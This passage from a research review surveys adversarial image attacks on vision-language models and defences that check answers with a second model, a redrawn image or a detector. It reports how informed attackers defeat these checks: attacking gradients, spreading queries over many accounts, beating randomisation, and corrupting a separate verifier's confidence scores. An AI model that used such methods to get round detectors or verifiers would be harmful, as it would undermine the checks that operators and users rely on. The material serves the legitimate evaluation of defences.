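The test closest to ORCA's setup is in an appendix to the same paper. The three LLaVA models described the Attack-Bard images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, chose a label from the description alone. The test ran Claude both without extended thinking and with up to 16,000 tokens of it.

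Extended thinking did not improve accuracy on attacked images when the descriptions came from plain LLaVA. One of the photographs shows an American coot, a black water bird. Plain LLaVA described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" both with and without extended thinking. FARE-LLaVA described a black duck, and Claude chose "drake" both times. Delta2-LLaVA described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude chose "redshank", a wading bird, without extended thinking but "American coot" with it.

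The coot is a single example, but it illustrates the information limit. A report of a swimmer gives a model no reason to choose a coot over any other subject near water. "A black bird, possibly a duck" leaves only a few candidates on the list, and a model can choose between them by reasoning carefully. Even without extended thinking, Claude did better with descriptions from a hardened model than o1-v did with its maximum reasoning.

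Claude could not ask for a second description, though, and saw only one model's report at a time. A checking procedure might have asked another model what was in the water.

### Current reasoning models

More recent models are still vulnerable. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved the attack on GPT-4o and o1 described earlier. With a budget of 16/255, its targeted perturbations succeeded on 60 of 100 image pairs against GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and on 97 against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

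These figures are approximate, because a language model judged the answers and another test in the paper, at what seems to be the same setting, gives 69 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The success rate also depends heavily on the budget. Against the GPT-6 models, the attack succeeded on 44 to 51 per cent of pairs at 8/255 and on at most 20 per cent at 4/255.

Both models ran at a low reasoning effort, so the results do not show whether longer reasoning would help. The evidence on that comes from o3, an older OpenAI model that reasons about images. The attack succeeded against o3 on 98 per cent of pairs, compared with 99 per cent for GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first. By a stricter measure, o3's answer contained every keyword for the target picture in only 23 per cent of cases, so it often described the false scene in general terms but not every detail. In some cases o3 noticed suspicious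 artefacts in the image and still described the false content.

That last failure suggests that reasoning could help even when it can't recover the right answer. A model that notices artefacts could decline to answer, as Bing Chat did on 30 per cent of the Attack-Bard images. The information limit allows this, because the reports may show that something is wrong even when they no longer show what the picture contains. But a checking procedure would need a rule for what to do when a model mentions artefacts, and o3 did not apply one on its own.

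Some reasoning models can also use tools to crop or enlarge the picture while they think. This could help more than reasoning alone, because each crop is a new input to the encoder and may recover a detail lost in the first pass. But every crop still consists of altered pixels, and the strongest transfer attacks tend to produce perturbations that survive small changes to the image. The o3 result does not show how much these tools help, because it does not compare the same model with and without them.

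### Reasoning within one model and reports from several

Nearly all of these experiments add reasoning to a single model, or to a reader of a single model's description. They suggest that reasoning gains a few percentage points, and sometimes nothing, when the only visual evidence comes from an encoder that the perturbation has misled. They do not test reasoning when a second, separately trained model is also run on the same image. In the invented example, most of the reasoner's success came from having a detector's output to rely on.

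McDonald and colleagues found that reasoning gave its full benefit only in models hardened by adversarial training. Whether the same limit applies to a panel of ordinary checkers depends on why hardening helped. Taken literally, their hypothesis is that the model must have learned from data that resembles the attacked images. A simpler explanation is that reasoning helps whenever the image vectors still encode what the image shows, and that hardening is one way to preserve this information. Using a different encoder from the attacker's surrogates could be another.

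The LLaVA results can't separate these explanations, because the hardened models had both advantages. Testing an unhardened reasoning model whose encoder is unrelated to the surrogates could separate them. If the perturbation barely affects the model's vectors and longer reasoning helps as much as it does on clean images, adversarial training is not essential. If the vectors barely change but longer reasoning helps less than on clean images, unfamiliar images are themselves a problem, and ordinary checkers would have the same problem.

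With a system like ORCA, a researcher could also measure the effects of reasoning and evidence separately. Running the same text-only reasoner on stored reports about a set of attacked images, at several levels of effort, would show how much more reasoning helps when the evidence is fixed. To measure the effect of evidence, the researcher could keep the effort fixed and add reports from one checker at a time.

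## Checking by redrawing the image, rephrasing the question or asking a second classifier

Besides consulting a second vision-language model about a suspicious image, a checking procedure can have an image generator redraw the picture from the protected model's caption, compare the model's label with a second classifier's, or examine the image for signs of tampering. It can also ask the protected model the same question in different words, which doesn't require another model to process the image. Unlike ORCA, these designs all began as defences, and their developers also attacked most of them.

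### Redrawing the picture from the caption

If an attack makes the protected model describe a photograph of a cat as a street market, a picture drawn from that description will look nothing like the photograph. Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, turn this into a test. (They first posted the paper in June 2024 and have since revised it.) The protected model receives the image x and returns a text. A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion draws a new picture, x′, from that text. An encoder I turns both pictures into vectors, and the procedure computes the cosine of the angle between them:

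S = I(x) · I(x′) / (‖I(x)‖ ‖I(x′)‖).

MirrorCheck flags the image as adversarial if S is below a threshold τ. With several encoders, it averages their values of S. It uses only the protected model's text output, so the defender needs only query access.

Fares and colleagues avoid the simpler method of comparing the caption directly with the photograph, without drawing anything, because models that match images to text are bad at word order and at relations between objects. Their results support this choice. When CLIP compared captions with photographs directly, it correctly classified only 51 to 62 per cent of images as clean or attacked. Half of the images were attacked, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

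They set τ to the value at which the share of attacked images flagged most exceeds the share of clean images flagged. The method therefore needs examples of attacked images to choose τ, although it trains nothing.

For UniDiffuser, one of the protected models, the average similarity with one of the encoders was 0.72 on clean images and 0.41 on attacked ones. But some clean images scored as low as 0.24 and some attacked images as high as 0.87, so any threshold would misclassify some images. The full version of MirrorCheck classified between 81 and 99 per cent of images correctly in eleven of twelve combinations of protected model and attack, and 67 per cent in the twelfth, an attack on MiniGPT-4. Zhao and colleagues had found that this attack changes MiniGPT-4's answers much less than BLIP's, and if the caption is still right, the redrawn picture resembles the input and there is nothing to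 detect. That may not fully explain the low score, since three competing methods reached 85 per cent on the same combination.

One of the competing methods was close to the plain vote missing from ORCA's tests. It gave the same image to five vision-language models, including the protected one, and flagged the image if their responses differed strongly. It scored only 57 to 70 per cent. Disagreement may have been such a poor signal because two correct captions of the same photograph can differ a great deal. Yes-or-no questions would suit a vote better.

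MirrorCheck can also fail. With UniDiffuser as the protected model and one version of CLIP as the encoder, the average similarity between the input and redrawn images was higher for attacked images (0.81) than for clean ones (0.75), and the procedure was right on only 37 per cent of images. The attacker had probably computed the perturbation on that encoder. The perturbation moves the encoder's vector for the photograph towards the false scene, the protected model describes the false scene, and the generator draws it, so the encoder produces similar vectors for the two pictures. A checker that uses the attacker's encoder is therefore worse than no checker, because it supplies evidence for the false caption.

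The attacks in these tests mostly made the model describe a completely different scene, so the picture redrawn from that description looks very different from the photograph. An attack that only adds a dog to the description of a cat on a sofa should be harder to catch, because a picture drawn from "a cat and a dog on a sofa" would still resemble the photograph.

### Two attacks on MirrorCheck, two results

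To make an informed attack harder, MirrorCheck picks the generator and encoders at random for each image and adds a little random noise to the encoders' weights. Even an attacker who knows every model in the collection doesn't know which ones will check the image.

Such an attacker also cannot directly compute a gradient from the redrawn picture back to the photograph's pixels, because the caption between them consists of separate words. To get around this, Fares and colleagues trained a small network that translates the protected model's internal state directly into the generator's input. The attack then searches for a perturbation that produces the false caption and also maximises the average similarity over all ten encoders. With three encoders, MirrorCheck was correct about 95 per cent of the time at low and medium noise, and with seven or more it was correct at least 98 per cent of the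 time at every noise level.

An appendix reports a second attack with a different objective, against which the defence does much worse. When the attacker knew every encoder in use, accuracy was between 50 and 85 per cent, rising roughly with the number of encoders. When the attacker did not know one of the encoders, accuracy was between 65 and 90 per cent. The paper describes this as high accuracy even under the strongest assumption, but guessing would achieve 50 per cent if half of the images were clean, as in its main tests.

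The lower figures are the better guide, because an attacker can use whichever method works best. Both tests were small. The first used ten image pairs, and a detector that catches ten attacks out of ten could still miss a quarter of them in the long run. The second seems to have used about 20 images, because all its results are multiples of 5 per cent. When the attack evaded the check, its false captions matched the intended text less closely, with a similarity of 0.60 to 0.67 compared with 0.73 for the ordinary attack.

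The ten encoders in the first test were all versions of CLIP or its open reproduction, OpenCLIP. Perturbations can transfer well between related encoders, so these ten may add less protection than three unrelated ones would. The checks are also slow. MirrorCheck takes about 15 seconds per image, although redrawing the image in fewer steps cuts this to 1.2 seconds with a small loss in accuracy.

### Requiring a classifier and CLIP to agree

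Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*, check an ordinary image classifier against CLIP. Their procedure, Multi-Shield, takes the classifier's label for the image, say "parrot". It then has CLIP compare the image with a short text for every possible label, such as "Picture of a parrot" or "Picture of a dog". If the best match is the classifier's own label, Multi-Shield returns it. If not, it abstains. In symbols, it abstains when

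R(x) = maxᵢ h(x, Pᵢ) − h(x, Pⱼ) > 0,

where h is CLIP's similarity between image and text, Pᵢ is the text for label i, and j is the classifier's label. The classifier only has to supply a label, so this too works with query access. The labels must mean something, though, because CLIP can't match a picture to "Class 1".

Villani and colleagues attacked their classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, at a budget of 8/255. Their "robust accuracy" counts both correct answers and abstentions on attacked images as successes. The table shows the two separately for five of their classifiers, as percentages of images. The classifiers mislabelled the remaining attacked images.

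| Classifier | Clean, correct alone | Clean, correct with Multi-Shield | Attacked, correct | Attacked, rejected | Informed attack, correct | Informed attack, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes), ordinary | 94.8 | 92.7 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 20.0 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | 88.7 | 87.0 | 66.1 | 27.2 | 68.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), hardened | 70.9 | 63.8 | 10.0 | 78.7 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
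| Food photographs, ordinary convolutional | 80.3 | 77.3 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 48.2 | 26.2 |
| Food photographs, ordinary transformer | 86.2 | 83.4 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 15.5 | 12.4 |

Against an attack aimed only at the classifier, Multi-Shield rejects nearly everything that the classifier gets wrong. For ordinary classifiers, all of its successes are rejections. With Multi-Shield, the ImageNet classifier in the table scores higher on attacked images (88.7) than on clean ones (63.8), because the paper's scoring counts a rejection as a success on an attacked image and an error on a clean one.

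The informed attacker has full access to the classifier and to CLIP, and looks for an image that both give the same wrong label. On CIFAR-10 with the ordinary classifier, this worked for about 80 per cent of images. Multi-Shield abstained on only 0.4 per cent, so the remaining protection came from the difficulty of fooling both models in the same way. For hardened classifiers, Multi-Shield raised the score under informed attack by an average of only 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet.

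The results for ordinary classifiers depend heavily on architecture. Villani and colleagues protected two convolutional networks and one transformer on four datasets. Under informed attack, the convolutional networks averaged 55 per cent robust accuracy across the datasets and the transformer only 26 per cent. The transformer did worst on every dataset. The paper doesn't discuss why, but the CLIP encoders it describes are also transformers, and one perturbation should mislead two models more easily if they respond to similar patterns. If that is the reason, choosing a checker that differs from the protected model helps the defender considerably, even when the attacker has the weights of both.

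Villani and colleagues also tested Deep Neural Rejection, an older detector that reads several internal layers of the classifier. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, it scored 96.1 per cent against the simple attack, compared with 91.9 per cent for Multi-Shield. Against the informed attack, it scored zero and Multi-Shield scored 20.2 per cent, so a defender who tested only with the simple attack would have chosen the wrong detector.

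### Looking for the perturbation instead of the error

A4D, a detector introduced by Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, examines only the image, whereas MirrorCheck and Multi-Shield start from the protected model's answer. A4D relies on CLIP's sensitivity to perturbations, which shift CLIP's image vectors in a fairly consistent direction even when people see no change.

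A4D measures the similarity between the image and ten texts, among them "An image with noise", "An image with corrupted pixels" and "An image that contains tampering". Beforehand, it has measured the same ten similarities on 200 clean images from the intended source. It uses them to put the new similarities on a common scale, and combines the results into one score:

s = Σⱼ vⱼ (uⱼ − mⱼ) / dⱼ.

Here uⱼ is the image's similarity to text j, and mⱼ and dⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of that similarity on the clean images. The weights vⱼ give the direction in which the clean images' ten similarities vary most. A high score means the image is probably adversarial. The check takes about 9 milliseconds.

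Krakover and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a randomly picked attacked image gets a higher score than a randomly picked clean one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. For attacks computed on Wide-ResNet, a convolutional classifier, the AUC was 99.7 per cent for projected gradient descent and 99.8 per cent for AutoAttack. It was about 78 per cent for Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, two attacks that look for the smallest change that causes an error. It fell to about 63 per cent when the classifier was ConvNeXt, a newer network. The perturbations from Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool tend to follow the edges of objects, while those from the other two attacks look more like noise, which is mostly what the ten texts describe.

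A4D needs neither the classifier nor training on attacked images, but attacked images did influence its design. The team chose the texts by hand for how well they separated clean from attacked images. The wording matters, since "An image with noise" works but "A noisy image" is useless. To choose the rule for combining the similarities, the team compared four rules on attacked images. For one classifier, the scores from that comparison match the paper's main results to the second decimal, which suggests that the team used the same images to choose the rule and to test it.

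The paper reports no test against an attacker who knows about A4D. Such an attack looks easy to build, because CLIP's weights are public and the score is a smooth function of CLIP's image vector. An attacker could add the score to the error being optimised and lower it during the same search. Krakover and colleagues also assume that the 200 clean images represent those the detector will check later. If they don't, A4D could raise false alarms even without an attacker. For example, a detector calibrated on daylight pictures might well flag a grainy night photograph as tampered with.

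*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) instead trains a small neural network on clean and attacked images to tell the two apart. The method also compares the image with a set of general texts, grouped into seven categories, but it summarises the result for the network in 43 numbers rather than one. Some describe how strongly the image matches each category. Others measure whether related texts get similar scores, how far the scores are from those of clean images, and how much the scores change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast.

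When the detector was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, its AUC ranged from 91 to nearly 100 per cent. When it was trained only on projected gradient descent and tested on four other attacks, its AUC was still 90 to 99.8 per cent, including 90 to 99 per cent on Carlini–Wagner, where A4D is weak. However, the two papers are hard to compare because Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked the same CLIP-style model that their detector uses, and ran Carlini–Wagner in a setting that requires the model to be confident in its wrong answer. That setting takes a larger perturbation, which presumably makes the attack easier to detect.

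Training the detector did not protect it from attacks that were also optimised against it. Its mean AUC under these attacks was 79.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 83.8 per cent on another set of labelled photographs. It had been between 98 and 99.9 per cent for the same three attacks in the ordinary test, which used nearly the same encoder. Four older detectors that measure distances between image vectors did worse, averaging between 65 and 75 per cent under the same conditions.

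### Asking the same model in other words

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026), short for paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation, examines how much a defender can achieve without showing the image to another model. A text-only language model rewrites the user's question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions about single facts, such as whether an object is present or what colour it is. The protected model answers all fifteen questions. The language model then combines each group of three answers into one, and a majority vote among those five determines the final answer.

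In the main tests, the attacker had full access to LLaVA's weights and a budget of 2/255. On VQA-v2, a set of questions about photographs, the smaller LLaVA scored 86.2 per cent on clean images and 44.5 under attack. PDA raised these scores to 87.1 and 75.4. The version of LLaVA with the hardened FARE encoder scored 70.3 under attack. The following table compares PDA with other methods applied when the model is used, under the same attack. ImageNet-D consists of computer-generated pictures of objects in unusual settings.

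| Method | VQA-v2, attacked | ImageNet-D, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 25% |
| Reasoning several times and voting | 49% | 32% |
| LLaVA trained to reason in steps | 51% | 53% |
| JPEG compression | 68% | 51% |
| Random changes to the image | 70% | 55% |
| PDA | 75% | 57% |
| Random changes and PDA | 80% | 67% |

Sampling several answers to the same question hardly helps on VQA-v2, much as Li and Hai found for text, while rewording the question helps a lot. But small random changes to the image give most of that gain without a language model or extra questions.

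That pattern suggests that the perturbations often don't transfer to new wordings. The basic attack optimises the image for one question in one wording. An attack on the image vectors, which stay the same however the question is worded, might still mislead LLaVA on all fifteen.

Xu and colleagues tested three attacks computed on other models, including AttackVLM, which does aim at the vectors. On VQA-v2 these attacks lowered accuracy only to between 75 and 79 per cent, and PDA raised it by 2 to 4 points. If the attacked model was again the smaller LLaVA, PDA recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to these attacks, compared with about three quarters of that lost to the basic attack. On ImageNet-D, PDA raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points under the three attacks and by 13 points on clean images, so it helped less on attacked images, as ORCA did.

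The team also built informed attacks, which optimise the image for the average over many paraphrases, many ways of splitting the question, or both. PDA's score on VQA-v2 fell from 75 per cent to between 70 and 74. The drop is small, but there are signs that the attacks were weak. Attacking both parts at once did less damage than attacking either alone. In a separate test of the basic attack, quadrupling the budget to 8/255 lowered the unprotected model's accuracy only from 45 to 39 per cent, although an attacker with the weights and that budget should be able to lower it much further. None of the informed attacks targeted the image vectors.

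The text-only model in PDA can limit the accuracy of the whole system. Xu and colleagues tried four such models, apparently in a version that uses less computation, where the text model decides the final answer from five answers. Without a defence, the four image models they tested scored between 47 and 88 per cent on VQA-v2 under attack. With a small Llama model making the decisions, all four scored between 58 and 61 per cent, and the strongest, Ovis2, lost 27 points. Stronger text models avoided that loss but added at most 2 points to Ovis2's undefended score.

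A defender can undo much of the damage from a perturbation fitted to one question without running a second model on the image. There is little evidence that this works against perturbations that change what the model recognises in the image. PDA takes 15.5 seconds per image, about as long as MirrorCheck, compared with 4.5 seconds without a defence. A version that only uses voting over five paraphrases takes 5.5 seconds.

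### Rejecting an image and correcting an answer

PDA answers every question, while the other four designs can only withhold an answer or raise an alarm. Even if one of those four catches every attack, a person or another system still has to work out what the image shows. Rejecting an image is acceptable when a person can take over, such as a clerk reading a scanned cheque, but it is much less useful in a car, which has to respond to the road ahead whether or not the camera image is trustworthy.

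Rejection also helps an attacker who only wants to stop a service from working, because when all the models must agree, fooling one is enough to get a picture rejected. In most tests with ordinary classifiers, a simple attack on the classifier makes Multi-Shield reject more than 90 per cent of the pictures. Correcting the answer instead of rejecting the picture avoids this problem but makes failures harder to notice, because a wrong correction looks like any other answer.

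Scores for the two services are therefore not comparable, even when both papers call them robustness. On attacked food photographs, Multi-Shield with the convolutional classifier scores 97.7 per cent and gives no correct label. PDA's 75 per cent on VQA-v2 consists of correct answers. A fair comparison would report the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, on clean and on attacked images. (A theorem does link how well anyone could detect perturbations to how well anyone could classify perturbed images, but it says nothing about which service a particular user needs.)

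### False alarms when attacks are rare

Tests of detectors usually contain as many attacked images as clean ones, whereas in most services attacks are probably rare. In one test with five encoders, MirrorCheck flagged 89.5 per cent of attacked images and 10.5 per cent of clean ones. Suppose a service receives 100,000 images and one in a thousand is adversarial. MirrorCheck would flag about 90 of the 100 attacked images and 10,490 of the 99,900 clean ones. The probability that a flagged image is adversarial is

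(0.001 × 0.895) / (0.001 × 0.895 + 0.999 × 0.105) = 0.0085,

or about 1 in 118. If a person needs 30 seconds to look at each alarm, finding those 90 images takes 88 hours. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the detector could flag no more than 0.09 per cent of clean images. The lowest rate in the paper's table is 7.5 per cent.

If one image in ten were adversarial, about half of the same detector's alarms would be correct. It could therefore suit a service under sustained attack but be useless for a family photo album.

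Fares and colleagues varied the share of clean images from 50 to 99.9 per cent and report that accuracy improved as that share rose. Accuracy is not very informative in that range, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right on 99.9 per cent of images at the upper end.

Their rule for setting the threshold doesn't take rarity into account either. If p is the share of attacked images, the defender wants to minimise

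p × (cost of a miss) × (share of attacks missed) + (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm) × (share of clean images flagged).

MirrorCheck maximises the gap between the share of adversarial images flagged and the share of clean images flagged. This gives the same threshold only if p times the harm of a miss equals (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm. When one image in a thousand is adversarial, a miss would have to be 999 times as harmful as a false alarm. A defender who considers a miss less harmful than that should lower τ, which means fewer alarms but more missed attacks.

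A detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks when it is limited to few false alarms, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that flag far too many clean images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested a reduced version of their detector that had an AUC of 94.7 per cent. It caught 74.1 per cent of the attacks when set to flag 5 per cent of clean images.

Some alarms on clean images are still useful because they reveal real errors. If the protected model describes an ordinary photograph wrongly, the picture MirrorCheck redraws from that description may not match the photograph. Multi-Shield also withholds some wrong labels on images that were not attacked. A4D cannot catch such errors because it does not use the model's answer.

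A correcting procedure raises no alarms, so any harm it does on clean images shows up as lower clean accuracy. When attacks are as rare as in this example, a loss of even one percentage point would outweigh any gain under attack, because it would mean 999 more wrong answers on clean images, while the procedure could correct at most 100 on attacked ones. PDA raised accuracy on clean VQA-v2 questions by 0.9 points with the smaller LLaVA and lowered it by 0.7 points with the larger one.

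### The designs side by side

The last column of the table gives results against attackers who knew about the defence. These results measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the designs.

| Design | Does another model examine the image? | Access to the protected model | Use of attacked images | Service | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | Yes, one or more encoders | Queries | To set the threshold | Rejects | 50–85% of images judged correctly if the attacker knows all encoders; 71–99% in the other test |
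| Multi-Shield | Yes, CLIP | Queries | None | Rejects | 17–74% of images answered correctly or rejected |
| A4D | Yes, CLIP | None | To choose the texts and the combining rule | Rejects | No test reported |
| PDA | No, only a text model helps | Queries | None | Corrects | 70–74% correct on VQA-v2, 53–55% on ImageNet-D |
| Response profiles | In the tests, the detector reads the attacked model itself | Image vectors | To train the detector | Rejects | Mean AUC of 79% and 84% on two datasets |

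None of the five methods both corrects answers and uses a separate model to examine the image. ORCA does both, but its team did not test it against an informed attacker.

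## What happens when the attacker aims at the checker

From outside, a checking procedure is one function that takes an image and returns an answer. If m is the protected model, c₁ to cₖ are the checkers and r is the rule that combines their answers, the procedure is

F(x) = r(m(x), c₁(x), …, cₖ(x)).

An attacker with access to F can treat it as a single model and search for a perturbation δ within the budget that makes F(x + δ) wrong. Researchers have found such perturbations for practically every ordinary image model they have attacked, and combining several of these models does not by itself prevent the attack.

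Checkers make the attacker's search harder, since under a unanimity rule each added checker can only reduce the number of perturbations that work. But the attacker needs to find only one per image. A perturbation computed for some other model gets past the whole procedure only by luck. If such perturbations succeed on 10 per cent of images, a search aimed at the procedure itself could succeed on anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent.

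### Obstacles for the attacker

The attacker may not know which checkers a service uses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* accepts that a defender may keep secret a model's weights or the random numbers drawn during use, but says a convincing test should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method, and send queries. If the checkers are public, like those in ORCA, this leaves the defender little to hide, because anyone who learns a checker's name can download its weights.

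A privately trained checker is harder to obtain, but the attacker may be able to build a substitute. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a classifier of handwritten digits that its developers had retrained to put adversarial images in a separate class. It caught 98.5 per cent of attacks by someone unaware of the defence. An attacker with its weights succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 per cent larger. An attacker who knew only the method trained a copy on different images, and 98 per cent of the perturbations computed on the copy also fooled the original. However, the copy had the same architecture and was trained on similar data, so the result is weaker evidence about a checker whose design is also secret.

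Random choice, as in MirrorCheck, also makes attacks harder. Another defence, which randomly resized and padded images before classifying them, kept 32.8 per cent accuracy under the strongest attack its developers tried. They dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". *Obfuscated Gradients* reports an attack that lowered the accuracy to zero, even when an image counted as misclassified only if the classifier got it wrong in all ten random draws. An attacker who knows the range of random choices can look for a perturbation that works for nearly all of them.

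Randomness can still force the attacker to make larger changes. Carlini and Wagner tested a detector that switches off random parts of a classifier and measures how much its predictions vary. Their attack evaded it 98 per cent of the time, but on CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large, though people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner considered this the best of the defences they examined, because it makes an attack on a known model about as hard as a transfer attack. That is less reassuring now, because transfer attacks have improved greatly since 2017.

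A checking procedure can also include steps that have no gradient, such as the captions in MirrorCheck and ORCA, but these may not stop an attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine defences and found that seven owed their apparent strength to missing or misleading gradients. Its attacks got around six of those seven completely and one partly. An attacker might not even need to get around the steps without gradients, because the checkers read the image directly. To make ORCA report a dog that isn't there, for example, an attacker only has to fool DETR, because ORCA treats a "yes" from DETR as final.

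Checking also makes each attempt slower. *Obfuscated Gradients* doesn't count this as protection, arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to defeat is no more robust than one that takes one second. That is reasonable if the attacker cares about a single valuable image, but less so if they want to alter a million images for a tiny profit on each. Delay matters most if the attacker has to query the service. At MirrorCheck's 15 seconds per image, 600 queries in a row would take two and a half hours, though an attacker who spread them over twenty accounts would need less than eight minutes.

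### A separate verifier at rising levels of access

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, measured what happens to a separate checker as the attacker gains access to it. Their attack leaves every word of the protected model's answer unchanged and corrupts only the judgement of whether that answer is right. It lowers the confidence score of right answers and raises the score of wrong ones, which matters for services that pass on an answer if the score is high and otherwise refer the question to a person.

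The team used four open vision-language models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and three sets of questions about photographs, including POPE. They formed twelve pairs of a protected model and a verifier, so that each model filled each role three times. The verifier received the image, the question and the protected model's answer, and scored how likely that answer was to be correct. The attack budget was 8/255, and the attacker always had full access to the protected model.

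The measure is AUROC, the same as the AUC used for detectors above, but here it measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones instead of attacked images from clean ones. Guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the scores are misleading because wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones.

The table shows the averages. The last column leaves out the three pairs with Molmo as the verifier because the attack's gradients did not exactly match the model that produced the scores.

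| Attacker's access to the verifier | AUROC, all 12 pairs | AUROC, 9 pairs with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 | 0.688 |
| None | 0.571 | 0.589 |
| Queries that return yes or no | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| Queries that return a score | 0.480 | 0.496 |
| Gradients | 0.287 | 0.223 |

The attack did limited damage when the attacker had no access to the verifier. On the same altered images, the verifier was far more reliable than the protected model's own confidence score, which had an AUROC of about 0.05. But attackers who could query the verifier's scores brought its AUROC slightly below chance. Those with its gradients lowered it to 0.287, which means a wrong answer scored higher than a right one in about 71 per cent of comparisons.

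The verifiers were weak even on clean images. Their AUROC of 0.655 means that they ranked the two answers wrongly in about a third of comparisons, whereas the typical confidence score read from inside a protected model had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.83. Individual verifiers ranged from 0.423 to 0.755, and two of them, both Molmo on POPE, were at or below chance before any attack. The stronger verifiers also got worse under attack. Gemma's AUROC when checking LLaVA's answers fell from 0.755 to 0.214 once the attacker had Gemma's gradients. Better verifiers than these might still hold up better.

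The results for no access and for yes-or-no queries are too close to rank. The no-access attack did at least as much damage in ten of the twelve pairs, but the margins of error overlap. The scoring method probably explains why the no-access attack looks this strong. For each answer, the no-access result uses the most harmful score among those for the clean image and the transferred perturbations. An attacker without access could not make that choice, because it requires seeing the verifier's scores. Picking the worst of several scores lowers AUROC even if the perturbations only shift the scores at random, so the no-access AUROC of 0.571 probably overstates the damage that transfer alone would do.

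All the verifier results also assume that the attacker knows which answers are right. This is a mild assumption for a single photograph, which the attacker can look at, but someone altering thousands of images automatically would have to guess. When the team's attacker used the protected model's own confidence as a guide, two scores read from inside that model still fell below chance on every model and question set, but only to between 0.26 and 0.46.

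An attacker using only yes-or-no queries changed the verifier's decision on about half of the answers. The decisions that did not change were mostly those where the verifier had been confident from the start. In the strongest pair, their scores on clean images were on average 0.335 from the decision boundary, compared with 0.047 for the decisions that changed. A defender could therefore use scores on clean images to estimate which decisions are likely to withstand this kind of attack. The requirement to leave the protected model's answer unchanged does not explain why some decisions held, because dropping it changed AUROC by at most 0.033.

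These results support some limits on queries. A service that returns only a verdict gives an attacker less information than one that returns a score. In the strongest pair, the attack needed a median of 132 queries to first change a verdict, compared with 52 to 63 with weaker verifiers. To stop most such attacks, a service would have to detect a few dozen queries about nearly identical images, possibly from different accounts. Query limits don't help if the attacker can run a copy of the verifier.

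The gradient attack makes one pair look more robust than it is. When Molmo checked Gemma's answers, AUROC was 0.754 on clean images and 0.744 under the gradient attack, but an attack using score queries instead of gradients lowered it to 0.611. An attacker with gradients should do at least as well as one without, and *Obfuscated Gradients* lists the reverse among the signs that an attack has failed for technical reasons. Here, the mismatched gradients explain the failure.

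To show the practical effect of a reversed score, the team simulated a service that accepts an answer only if a confidence score read from inside the model is high enough. At the natural error rate on POPE, InternVL's answers were right 89.5 per cent of the time without this filter. The filter raised accuracy among accepted answers to 96.1 per cent on clean images. Under an attack aimed at the filter, that accuracy fell to 42.8 per cent, so the service would have done much better to accept every answer.

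ORCA differs from this set-up in ways that could help or hurt it. It has several checkers, which answer questions about the image themselves instead of judging another model's answer. An attacker must change the answers of several models, except where a yes from DETR is enough to decide the result. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not test this harder attack. The closest measurement comes from Villani and colleagues, whose attack on Multi-Shield made an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and CLIP agree on a wrong label for about 80 per cent of images.

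### Earlier defences and what became of them

Earlier detectors had the same problem. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers, most of them less than a year old. Against a stronger attack, six did much worse than their developers had believed, even though the attacker knew nothing about them, and none of the ten withstood an attacker who knew everything about them.

One detector worked on handwritten digits because clean images of them have black borders, which perturbations disturb. On CIFAR-10, where the images have no such borders, it detected no difference between clean and attacked images. The least effective detectors used a second neural network to recognise attacked images. This did not surprise Carlini and Wagner, since an attacker who can fool one network can probably fool two.

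An informed attacker's first failure is weak evidence that a defence works. The randomised detector still caught 60 per cent of the adversarial images in Carlini and Wagner's initial attack, and it would have looked fairly strong if they had stopped there. Their revised attack reached the 98 per cent success mentioned above.

Combining weak defences did not help much either. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three combinations with full knowledge of each. One consisted of a general digit classifier and a set of specialists, each trained on some of the digits. It assigned full confidence to an answer only if the general classifier and all the relevant specialists agreed. The attack made them agree on a wrong digit, chosen in advance, for every picture. The changes needed, measured over the whole picture, were on average 81 per cent larger than those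 needed to fool a single classifier.

He and colleagues also combined three detectors developed by different groups, and flagged an image as adversarial if any one of them flagged it. Evading all three required changes 60 per cent larger than those needed to fool an unprotected classifier, but the changes were still invisible. Images made to evade one detector often evaded another. Two of the detectors were neural networks, and images that evaded either of them also evaded the third, a statistical test, at least 92 per cent of the time. Images made to evade the statistical test evaded the networks only about 20 per cent of the time.

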